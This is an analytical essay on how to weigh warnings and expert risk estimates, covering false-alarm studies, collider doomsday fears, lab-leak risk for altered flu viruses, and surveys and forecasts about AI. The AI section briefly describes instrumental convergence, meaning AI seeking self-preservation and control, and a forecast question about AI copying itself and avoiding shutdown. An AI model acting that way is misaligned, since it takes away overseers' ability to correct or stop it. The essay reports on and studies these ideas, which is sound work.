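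Hansen and Tickner agree that the evidence does not support the warning about the vaccine. But they don't count it among their four false alarms, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine and no regulation followed. Their definition is reasonable for studying whether regulators overreact, but it is a poor guide for a parent, who can act on a false alarm without waiting for a regulator.

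The same gap leaves out companies that withdraw a safe product. Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, is another of the 11 unregulated alarms. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming it caused birth defects. Later research did not support the claims, and the same combination of ingredients returned to the American market in 2013.

The MMR scare also fits poorly with Mazur's best sign of a true warning, which is that it comes from a recognised institution. Wakefield worked at a London teaching hospital and published in one of the world's leading medical journals, so a reader in 1998 who relied on that sign would have had reason to believe him. The better clue that the warning was weak was that it depended on 12 children and on people's memories.

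### Famous warnings and forgotten ones

Neither study can show how often outside warnings in general are false. Lawless's team chose from controversies that had reached the national news, so Mazur's 58 per cent is the share of famous warnings that were true. The sample leaves out most warnings that nobody took up and many that a manufacturer quietly accepted and fixed.

Counting only the warnings that became famous can bias the result in either direction. Suppose there were 1,000 warnings, of which 100 were true. If 18 of the true warnings and 13 of the 900 false ones became famous, a researcher would get Mazur's figures, even though only 10 per cent of the warnings were true. Now suppose 900 were true, but companies dealt with most of those before any controversy began. If 18 of the true warnings and 13 of the 100 false ones became famous, the researcher would get the same figures, even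 though 90 per cent of the warnings were true.

Thirty-one cases is a small sample, even for famous warnings alone. If the cases had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 41 to 74 per cent.

Hansen and Tickner's list is even less like a random sample, because it includes only cases that someone had already called false alarms and so leaves out warnings that everyone accepts as true. Their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers is unsupported, because they did not count missed dangers in the same way. The agency had deliberately chosen missed dangers for its case studies. Similarly, the 2023 review *Health Scares* draws on research about unexplained reactions and unfounded fears, so it can describe such fears but not show how common they are among all warnings. Its examples include hormone replacement therapy, which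 Hansen and Tickner list as a real risk for breast cancer.

### Which outsiders to heed

Mazur's comparison between sources may be more widely useful than his overall rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the 31 warnings included 16 from ordinary research, 13 of them true, and 15 from officials or citizen groups, five of them true. Research would then be the source of 72 per cent of the true warnings and 23 per cent of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. The ratio for the other sources would be about 0.36.

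If only one warning in ten were true overall, a warning from ordinary research would have about a 26 per cent chance of being true, compared with 4 per cent for one from an official or a citizen group. This calculation assumes that the source of a warning did not affect its chance of becoming famous, which may be wrong. A campaign group can work for years to get a weak claim into the news, and few laboratories would do that.

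An outsider who has measured something deserves more attention than one who has only raised an alarm, and so, to some extent, does a campaigner or writer who relies on good measurements. The measurements probably matter more than the type of employer. David Graham, for example, worked for a government agency, but he based his warning about Vioxx on patients' medical records. When a citizen group cites no research, its warning may be a reason to start some, though there may be nothing to measure if nobody has ever observed the event.

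Saccharin and MMR show that a single study is not enough to confirm a warning either. Both warnings came from scientists, and both failed when other scientists studied how saccharin acts in the human body and tested the MMR claim in far more than the original 12 children. A parent in 1998 could not have known what larger MMR studies would find, but could have asked whether anyone had done one yet.

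## Rare catastrophes that no one has observed

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. The machine smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light, and critics worried that a collision might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could pull in ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. Nobody had ever seen a strangelet, so neither side had a track record to cite.

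Almost everyone who could judge the danger worked in the field that wanted to use the collider. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists for a report, and three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote a second one. The law professor Eric Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, points out that the first group included people who planned to do experiments at RHIC. The CERN theorists' interests are less clear. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC could have helped CERN, in which case their reassurance went against their own interest. But CERN was also planning a similar experiment, which raised the same fear.

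### What the Moon's survival proves

Both groups had theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets were very unlikely. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The two groups used the survival of the Moon and the stars to calculate upper limits on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years. The CERN theorists' main limit was 1 in 50 million. The Brookhaven group's limit, on its most cautious assumptions, was about 1 in 10,000, which it said left "a comfortable margin of error".

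In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) asked whether the limits placed on RHIC's risk were reassuring by themselves. He did not argue that RHIC was dangerous, and thought the true risk might well be zero. The CERN theorists had written that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, but at a risk of 1 in 50 million per decade, running it that long would carry a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

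Kent also multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion, and found that the CERN limit allows an average of up to 120 deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and argued that an equivalent risk of killing everyone at once is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called this multiplication "absurd". Yet British rules on nuclear waste already limited the risk of killing a handful of people to about one in a million a year. Kent calculated that a consistent limit for killing everyone would be about one in a million billion a year. He conceded that a full comparison of costs and benefits might show that this limit was too strict.

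In 2015 he suggested how the Brookhaven group might have gone wrong. The Moon's survival rules out a large risk much more firmly than a small one. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, so the Moon's survival seems overwhelmingly reassuring. But if RHIC had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the expected number would be about one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

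After Kent complained, the Brookhaven group recalculated its most cautious limit as 1 in 100,000, removed the comforting words and said the theoretical arguments were enough. Kent knew of no effort by Brookhaven to tell the public. In April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version.

Kent made a mistake too. He gave the limit of 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 5,000, and corrected it only after Johnson, a lawyer, asked about it. The mistake did not affect his argument. Kent was not entirely an outsider either, since CERN had supported his work financially.

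### How a judge could weigh the physics

The next scare was about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Critics feared it would create tiny black holes that might swallow the Earth. People sued to stop it, but when Johnson wrote in 2009, no court had ruled on whether it was dangerous. He thought a judge could rule without settling the physics, by asking how likely the physicists were to be wrong.

A judge would first look at how settled the theory was. In 1999 physicists said that colliders would be too weak to make black holes for the foreseeable future. By 2001 theorists had shown that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions. CERN replied in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that if dangerous black holes were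 possible, cosmic rays should have made some that destroyed eight white dwarf stars that still exist.

Ordinary mistakes in data, calculations and assumptions come next. The data on five of the eight stars came from one 2007 paper, whose authors could hardly have expected anyone to use it to judge the Earth's safety.

Johnson also thinks the judge should ask whether the group discourages doubt. At a CERN talk, the physicist John Ellis asked colleagues to raise their hands if they believed the black holes would be stable, then joked that he was holding a laser.

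Finally, a judge would consider the assessors' interests. Everyone who wrote the two main papers on LHC black holes had ties to CERN. Johnson adds that a physicist with private doubts has little reason to voice them. The doubter would be ridiculed if the machine turned out to be safe, and would get no credit if it destroyed the Earth, because no one would survive.

This is a practical test, but almost any large scientific project would do badly on it. It helps a judge decide how far to rely on the physicists' reassurance, but it doesn't show whether the black holes are dangerous. Johnson thought disaster was very unlikely. His history also makes the physicists look as if they changed their arguments more than they did. Giddings and Mangano kept the argument that black holes evaporate and added others in case it was wrong.

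### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Three Oxford researchers, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed a similar idea as a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the safety argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is right. Its readers need P(X), the overall chance of disaster, which also includes the chance that the argument is wrong and disaster follows.

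Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The listener thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. That makes the chance of a flawed argument and a disaster one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The listener's overall estimate would barely change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

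The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument fails, as the table shows. The other numbers stay the same.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Compared with the report's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 times |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | twice |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | the same |

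Retraction and error rates give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Journals formally retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. In one model, the rate rises to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal receives as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get doses wrong 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on them. The CERN theorists' paper on RHIC had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the paper would be 0.3 per cent.

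The chance of disaster given a flaw is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it is for the LHC. A physicist could fairly reply that finding a hole in a safety paper only returns the listener to what they believed before reading it, and gives no reason to expect the Earth to be destroyed. Ord and colleagues accept something like this for dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of ending the world. Strangelets and black holes are harder to dismiss, because physicists had at least described how they might destroy the Earth.

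The history of RHIC supports both sides. In 2005, five years after the machine started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another flaw in the safety argument. It gave too much weight to the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. They repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The published argument was therefore flawed, a possibility the formula accounts for, but correcting it did not show that the machine was dangerous.

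Experts' very small estimates of the probability of a catastrophe should reassure listeners less than they seem to. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. At that level, the risk if the physics is right is effectively zero, and all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the physics is wrong.

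A second safety argument can reduce that risk. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if the arguments share assumptions, so that the second is flawed one time in ten when the first is, the chance is one in 10,000. Kent makes this point about RHIC, where the evidence from the Moon relied on some of the theory it was supposed to back up.

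### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it was equivalent to 15 million. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and their model left out reactions of the heavier form, lithium-7, that supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*. According to Johnson, a later test in the same series, Castle Romeo, produced about three times the predicted yield because of the same mistake.

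The designers were among the world's best-informed insiders, knew the stakes and had no obvious reason to want the wrong answer. They understood the relevant theory but applied it in too narrow a model. Bravo is therefore good evidence that careful experts can make a serious error in an important calculation. It is weaker evidence about how likely such an error is to lead to disaster. Everyone knew that the bomb would explode and misjudged only its power, whereas an error in a collider report would have to hide something that nobody had ever seen.

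### Flu viruses that spread between ferrets

In 2012 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, published experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. About 60 per cent of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus did not spread easily between people. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations might start a pandemic, but critics feared that an altered virus would escape and cause the pandemic itself.

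In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that an accidental laboratory infection would cause a pandemic. They started with American records of high-security laboratories, which showed four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. They put the chance that one infection would spread around the world at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for each laboratory each year.

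They then estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lower figure appears to be a slip. They assumed that 24 per cent of seven billion people would catch the virus and 1 per cent of those would die, which gives about 17 million.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied in January 2015 that the risk at his own laboratory was negligible. He estimated that each worker's yearly chance of catching an infection there and spreading it to someone else was between 0.25 and 3 in a trillion. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so the yearly risk for the whole laboratory was between 1 in 400 billion and 1 in 33 billion. That is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, even though Fouchier counted any onward spread and they counted only pandemics.

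The table shows where the gap comes from.

| Fouchier's step | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viruses: no recorded infections, treated as fewer than one | 4 | American records |
| Count 10 workers instead of the average 34 | 3.4 | American records |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | Studies of ordinary flu |
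| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Studies of flu |
| Treated workers release less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing flu studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | About 100 contacts cut to one or none |
| Virus spreads less well in people | 2 | Assumption |

Together, the two factors of 100 contribute a factor of 10,000 to the 40 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed both in their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*. They thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, and only if someone noticed the infection in time. They called the factor for quarantine a guess. Quarantine also works only on people known to be infected. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, a quarantine that cuts spread from the other nine a hundredfold cuts total spread only about ninefold.

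Fouchier's calculation treats the safeguards as independent, but one mistake could defeat several of them. Three accidents had recently come to light at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent material out of a secure laboratory, wrongly believing it harmless or uncontaminated. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated colleagues don't protect someone who opens the package elsewhere. If such mistakes infected someone once in 10,000 laboratory-years (an invented figure), and 5 per cent of those infections spread widely, they would add a risk of 5 in a million per laboratory-year. That is a twentieth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, but about 170,000 times Fouchier's highest.

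Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too, several of which they listed themselves. Their accident rate came from laboratories that handled many kinds of germs, often with fewer precautions than Fouchier's laboratory took. The altered virus might spread poorly in people or kill fewer than 1 per cent of those it infects. Fouchier was right that none of the four infections involved a virus, but finding no cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is statistically compatible with a true rate of about three cases over that many laboratory-years.

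Lynn Klotz (2015) assumed that 30 laboratories were all as safe as Fouchier's and put the chance of an escape that caused a pandemic at about 3 in 100,000. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, objected that Klotz had not justified how to adjust for safety measures, which he called "the key challenge in this debate". Fouchier faced the same challenge, since he had admitted that nobody knew how effective each measure was.

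Fouchier declared that he worked in the field, had public funding for it and was an inventor on a flu-related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby did not do such experiments but had publicly opposed them. A change in Fouchier's position is more revealing than either side's interests. He had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but in 2015 he argued that it would probably spread poorly between people. That may be an honest reassessment, but as Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out, the experiments are less useful for predicting human pandemics if he is right.

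The two sides even disagree about whether research has ever caused a pandemic. CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014) quotes Fouchier as saying that research "has never triggered a virus pandemic". His critics cite the H1N1 flu of 1977, which closely resembled strains from the 1950s and may have come from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened in 1977.

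### The American government's response

Flu researchers paused the work voluntarily for about a year from January 2012. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and ordered a review. The National Institutes of Health commissioned a risk assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that did not do the experiments. Its report, finished in 2016, mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones, partly because there was little good data on human error in laboratories. Such a comparison can show which experiments add the most risk, but not how often viruses escape.

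The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky projects individually. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) complained that outsiders could not see enough of these reviews and asked that they be published in advance. A 2023 editorial, *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, said the controversy over the flu experiments "was never resolved". The White House issued a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

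### Checks that need no track record

A listener can ask whether anyone without a stake has redone the calculation. Kent found the errors in the RHIC reports by reading published material, and Johnson, who is not a physicist, caught Kent's slip. The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested making such checks routine, with a "blue team" that assesses the danger as objectively as it can and a "red team" that tries to show the experiment is dangerous.

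This is possible only if experts state their assumptions. Fouchier's estimate may be far too low, but he published every step, so his critics could say which ones they rejected. Nobody could do that with a figure attributed to Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent could not find a calculation that produced such a number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large".

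Stating assumptions also lets readers see how easily a conclusion could change. After allowing for a small risk of extinction, the judge Richard Posner estimated that RHIC would cost society $100 million more than it was worth. When Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses, the value of the research and the value of a life, with others that seemed equally reasonable, RHIC's benefits exceeded its costs by $1.1 billion.

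Some of the events that could lead to an unprecedented disaster have happened before. No one has observed a pandemic caused by an altered flu virus, but laboratories can count infections, lost samples and broken gloves, and a risk estimate that gets those wrong deserves little trust. Counting accidents would also give experts the feedback they need to develop sound intuitions. Colliders offer much less to count, so the case for their safety depends more on having several arguments that could not all fail for the same reason.

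The same scrutiny applies to warnings. If a critic's argument implies a 99 per cent chance of disaster, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is only 1 per cent, the listener should put the chance of disaster at about 79 per cent. The listener also cannot refuse to use an estimate just because it is rough or disputed. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues, such estimates are often all there is, and doing nothing also carries risks.

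Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before anyone proposed a particular experiment. This would stop physicists who wanted to run a machine from calculating that the risk was at most 1 in 10,000 and then deciding that this was low enough.

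## Surveys and forecasts about AI, and how they turned out

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so people who warn of one have no track record on that question, just as people who feared strangelets had none. But AI researchers and forecasters have made many predictions about what AI would be able to do by a given date, and enough of those dates have passed to see who did well. Researchers have also answered surveys about the danger itself, and differences in the questions explain why the results seem contradictory.

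### Half of researchers, or one in thirty

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest set of probabilities. It draws on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

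A team at University College London got what looks like the opposite result when it asked researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that only 3 per cent of 3,718 answers named a threat to human existence. Malicious use came first, with 11 per cent. Another 4 per cent mentioned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, and smaller groups mentioned superintelligence or people losing their power to decide things. Apart from malicious use, these concerns appeared in at most about 10 per cent of answers.

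The same person could easily be among the 3,718 without mentioning extinction and also be in the half who give it a 10 per cent chance. Someone who thinks AI might end humanity in 2080 may worry more about fake videos at the next election. Karanam's title answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not", but this goes too far because the team asked only for each researcher's biggest worry.

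In the London survey, AI researchers in industry named extinction about as often as those in universities did. Their views on this question apparently did not differ by employer, unlike toxicologists' views of chemicals.

Small changes in wording also affect answers within a single survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

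The survey's questions about timing produced an even larger gap. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Their answers also depended on whether they were asked to give probabilities for set years or years for set probabilities. For the question about tasks, the 50 per cent point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 years away with the second. No single figure from the survey can therefore be taken as what AI researchers believe.

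The most alarming numbers come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answered again. Few of the 272 experts worked for the companies building the most advanced AI. The panel estimated that if governments and those companies carried on as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

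"Catastrophe" here covered more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The figures are also averages, which a few high answers can pull up. If nine experts in ten said 5 per cent and the tenth said 70, the average would be 11.5. The risks also overlap, as Saeri and colleagues point out. If 18 separate risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one by late 2030 would be 85 per cent, which is probably not what the panel meant.

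### Whether knowledge breeds concern

Researchers who dismiss the danger may not have studied it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested 111 AI experts on their familiarity with ideas from AI safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Another was *scalable oversight*, finding ways for people to supervise AI whose work is too complex or plentiful to check directly.

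For instrumental convergence, 63 per cent had either never heard of it or knew only the name. For scalable oversight, the figure was 58 per cent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. (Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, which can't be right if 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.)

Experts may have thought of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, and at least some of them must have been unfamiliar with the term. Many experts also did not know standard terms from their own field. For example, 43 per cent did not know *empirical risk minimization*, a basic idea in machine learning theory.

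The sample is a bigger problem. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. The sample included very few safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the survey. Every average that Field reports for safety researchers is consistent with a group of exactly seven people.

Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts would be a good way to start communicating about AI safety. That makes sense if learning about the arguments makes people worry, but even if the correlation is real, it may exist because people who are already worried read more about the subject. In a hypothetical group of 100 experts who never change their minds, 30 are worried. If 60 per cent of the worried ones and 10 per cent of the others study AI safety, then 72 per cent of those who have studied it will be worried, compared with 16 per cent of those who haven't.

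The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. A sceptic could use this to argue, just as weakly, that learning how AI works makes people less worried.

The share of people who agree with a general statement can be misleading when reported alone. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is a reasonable position.

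### Specialists and general forecasters

A better test of whether knowledge changes minds would be whether sceptics become worried after studying the arguments for weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute has done roughly this, beginning with a tournament described in its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. From June to October 2022, specialists in various dangers and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent.

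The institute then recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not for a follow-up in April and May 2023. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's median fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent.

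This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments. It is not decisive, because the institute chose people who already disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. The two groups also differed in much more than their opinion of AI. The institute chose the worried group partly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

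The sceptics and the worried participants mostly agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. The worried group thought about what more intelligent species have done to less intelligent ones, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument.

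The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Both groups also considered it informative whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that some of the agreement within each group was less independent than it looked.

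By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the forecasts for those questions. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened in AI. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

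| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the figures in each column gives the specialists about 65 times as much credit, but that ratio overstates the evidence because the four results were not independent. All of them depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. On any single question, the specialists' advantage was only a factor of two to four.

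The specialists may have forecast AI better because they were more optimistic, rather than because they knew more. People who devote their careers to a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, and in AI that bias helped. Specialists were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

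The institute also found that the more accurate participants were about as worried about long-term risks as the less accurate ones. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero.

Its newer project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the first two groups both expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months before. Superforecasters had changed their forecasts more, and now expected slightly faster progress than the experts did. For example, they thought that by 2028 AI would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030.

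They may both have underestimated the pace of progress again. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, AI could complete tasks of about an hour and a half at that success rate. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

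### The argument against deferring to company insiders

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* that people inside AI companies mostly don't see such jumps coming, and that journalists and policymakers should stop deferring to insiders' predictions about the technology's future.

Narayanan and his co-authors were prompted by a sudden change in what industry leaders were saying. For years, these leaders had said that making models larger would keep making them better. In November 2024, Agence France-Presse's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (2024) reported a "quietly growing belief in Silicon Valley" that this approach was reaching its limits. Ilya Sutskever, who had championed it at OpenAI, now said the age of scaling was over. Narayanan and his co-authors pointed out that Sutskever had needed to raise money for huge models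 at OpenAI, but now ran a new company that had much less to spend and needed to convince investors that size was not everything.

They then went through the reasons for trusting insiders. Seeing unreleased models puts insiders at most a few months ahead, because several companies are close behind one another and some publish their work. Academics have technical skill too, and forecasting depends at least as much on business and society as on engineering. Some insiders had hinted at alarming secrets, but when whistleblowers came forward, they relied on "the same kind of speculation that everyone else does" about the dangers of the models themselves. The essay concedes in a footnote that the whistleblowers did reveal new facts about OpenAI's safety procedures.

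The essay's own forecasts did quite well, which gives its argument some support, since its authors had no access to company secrets. They were right to warn against declaring scaling dead and to expect rapid short-term gains from letting models "think" for longer, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. They were more doubtful that producing millions of words of reasoning would help with real problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) describes how about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents worked for 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

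Their weakest claim is that a lead of a few months hardly matters. It matters little for predicting 2035, but in 2026 AI's performance on METR's measure doubled while one survey was open. Anthropic's staff had presumably worked with Mythos before METR published its result, so they would have had a good idea that a forecast of 3.4 hours by December was too low. Insiders' private knowledge is most useful for questions about the next few months, when the public also has the least time to find out for itself.

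### Predictions that have come due

Narayanan and his co-authors wished somebody would score every prominent insider's predictions from the past ten years. The table covers only a few well-known predictions from insiders, sceptics and surveys. Bold claims are more likely to become well known, so the table doesn't measure how often forecasters are wrong.

In August 2025, the sceptical technology writer Cal Newport told readers in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that they could ignore tech leaders' claims for now. The newsletter *Understanding AI* described the views of another sceptic, Ed Zitron, and of Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company. Kapoor and Narayanan write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, named after their April 2025 essay.

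| Who and when | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, 2016 | AI would outdo radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Missed: hospitals still need them |
| AI authors, 2023 | AI would probably take more than ten years to be able to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Far too slow |
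| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2024 | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026 | Partly right: true of some mathematics |
| Kapoor and Narayanan, April 2025 | AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections | Holding, barely |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could push unemployment to 10–20 per cent in one to five years | No sign by May 2026, but open until 2030 |
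| Newport, August 2025 | AI might not get much better | Wrong |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | This would be the decade of AI agents, not the year | Looks too slow for software |
| Zitron, October 2025 | OpenAI would collapse within a few years | Open |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues expected only six of its 39 tasks to take more than a decade, and solving one of these problems was among the six. In November 2026, three years after the survey, Anthropic's AI and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) after computers had checked every step.

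The respondents were insiders by profession, though not all worked for AI companies, and they were badly wrong about their own field. They also had trouble learning from earlier progress. For 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, respondents in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016.

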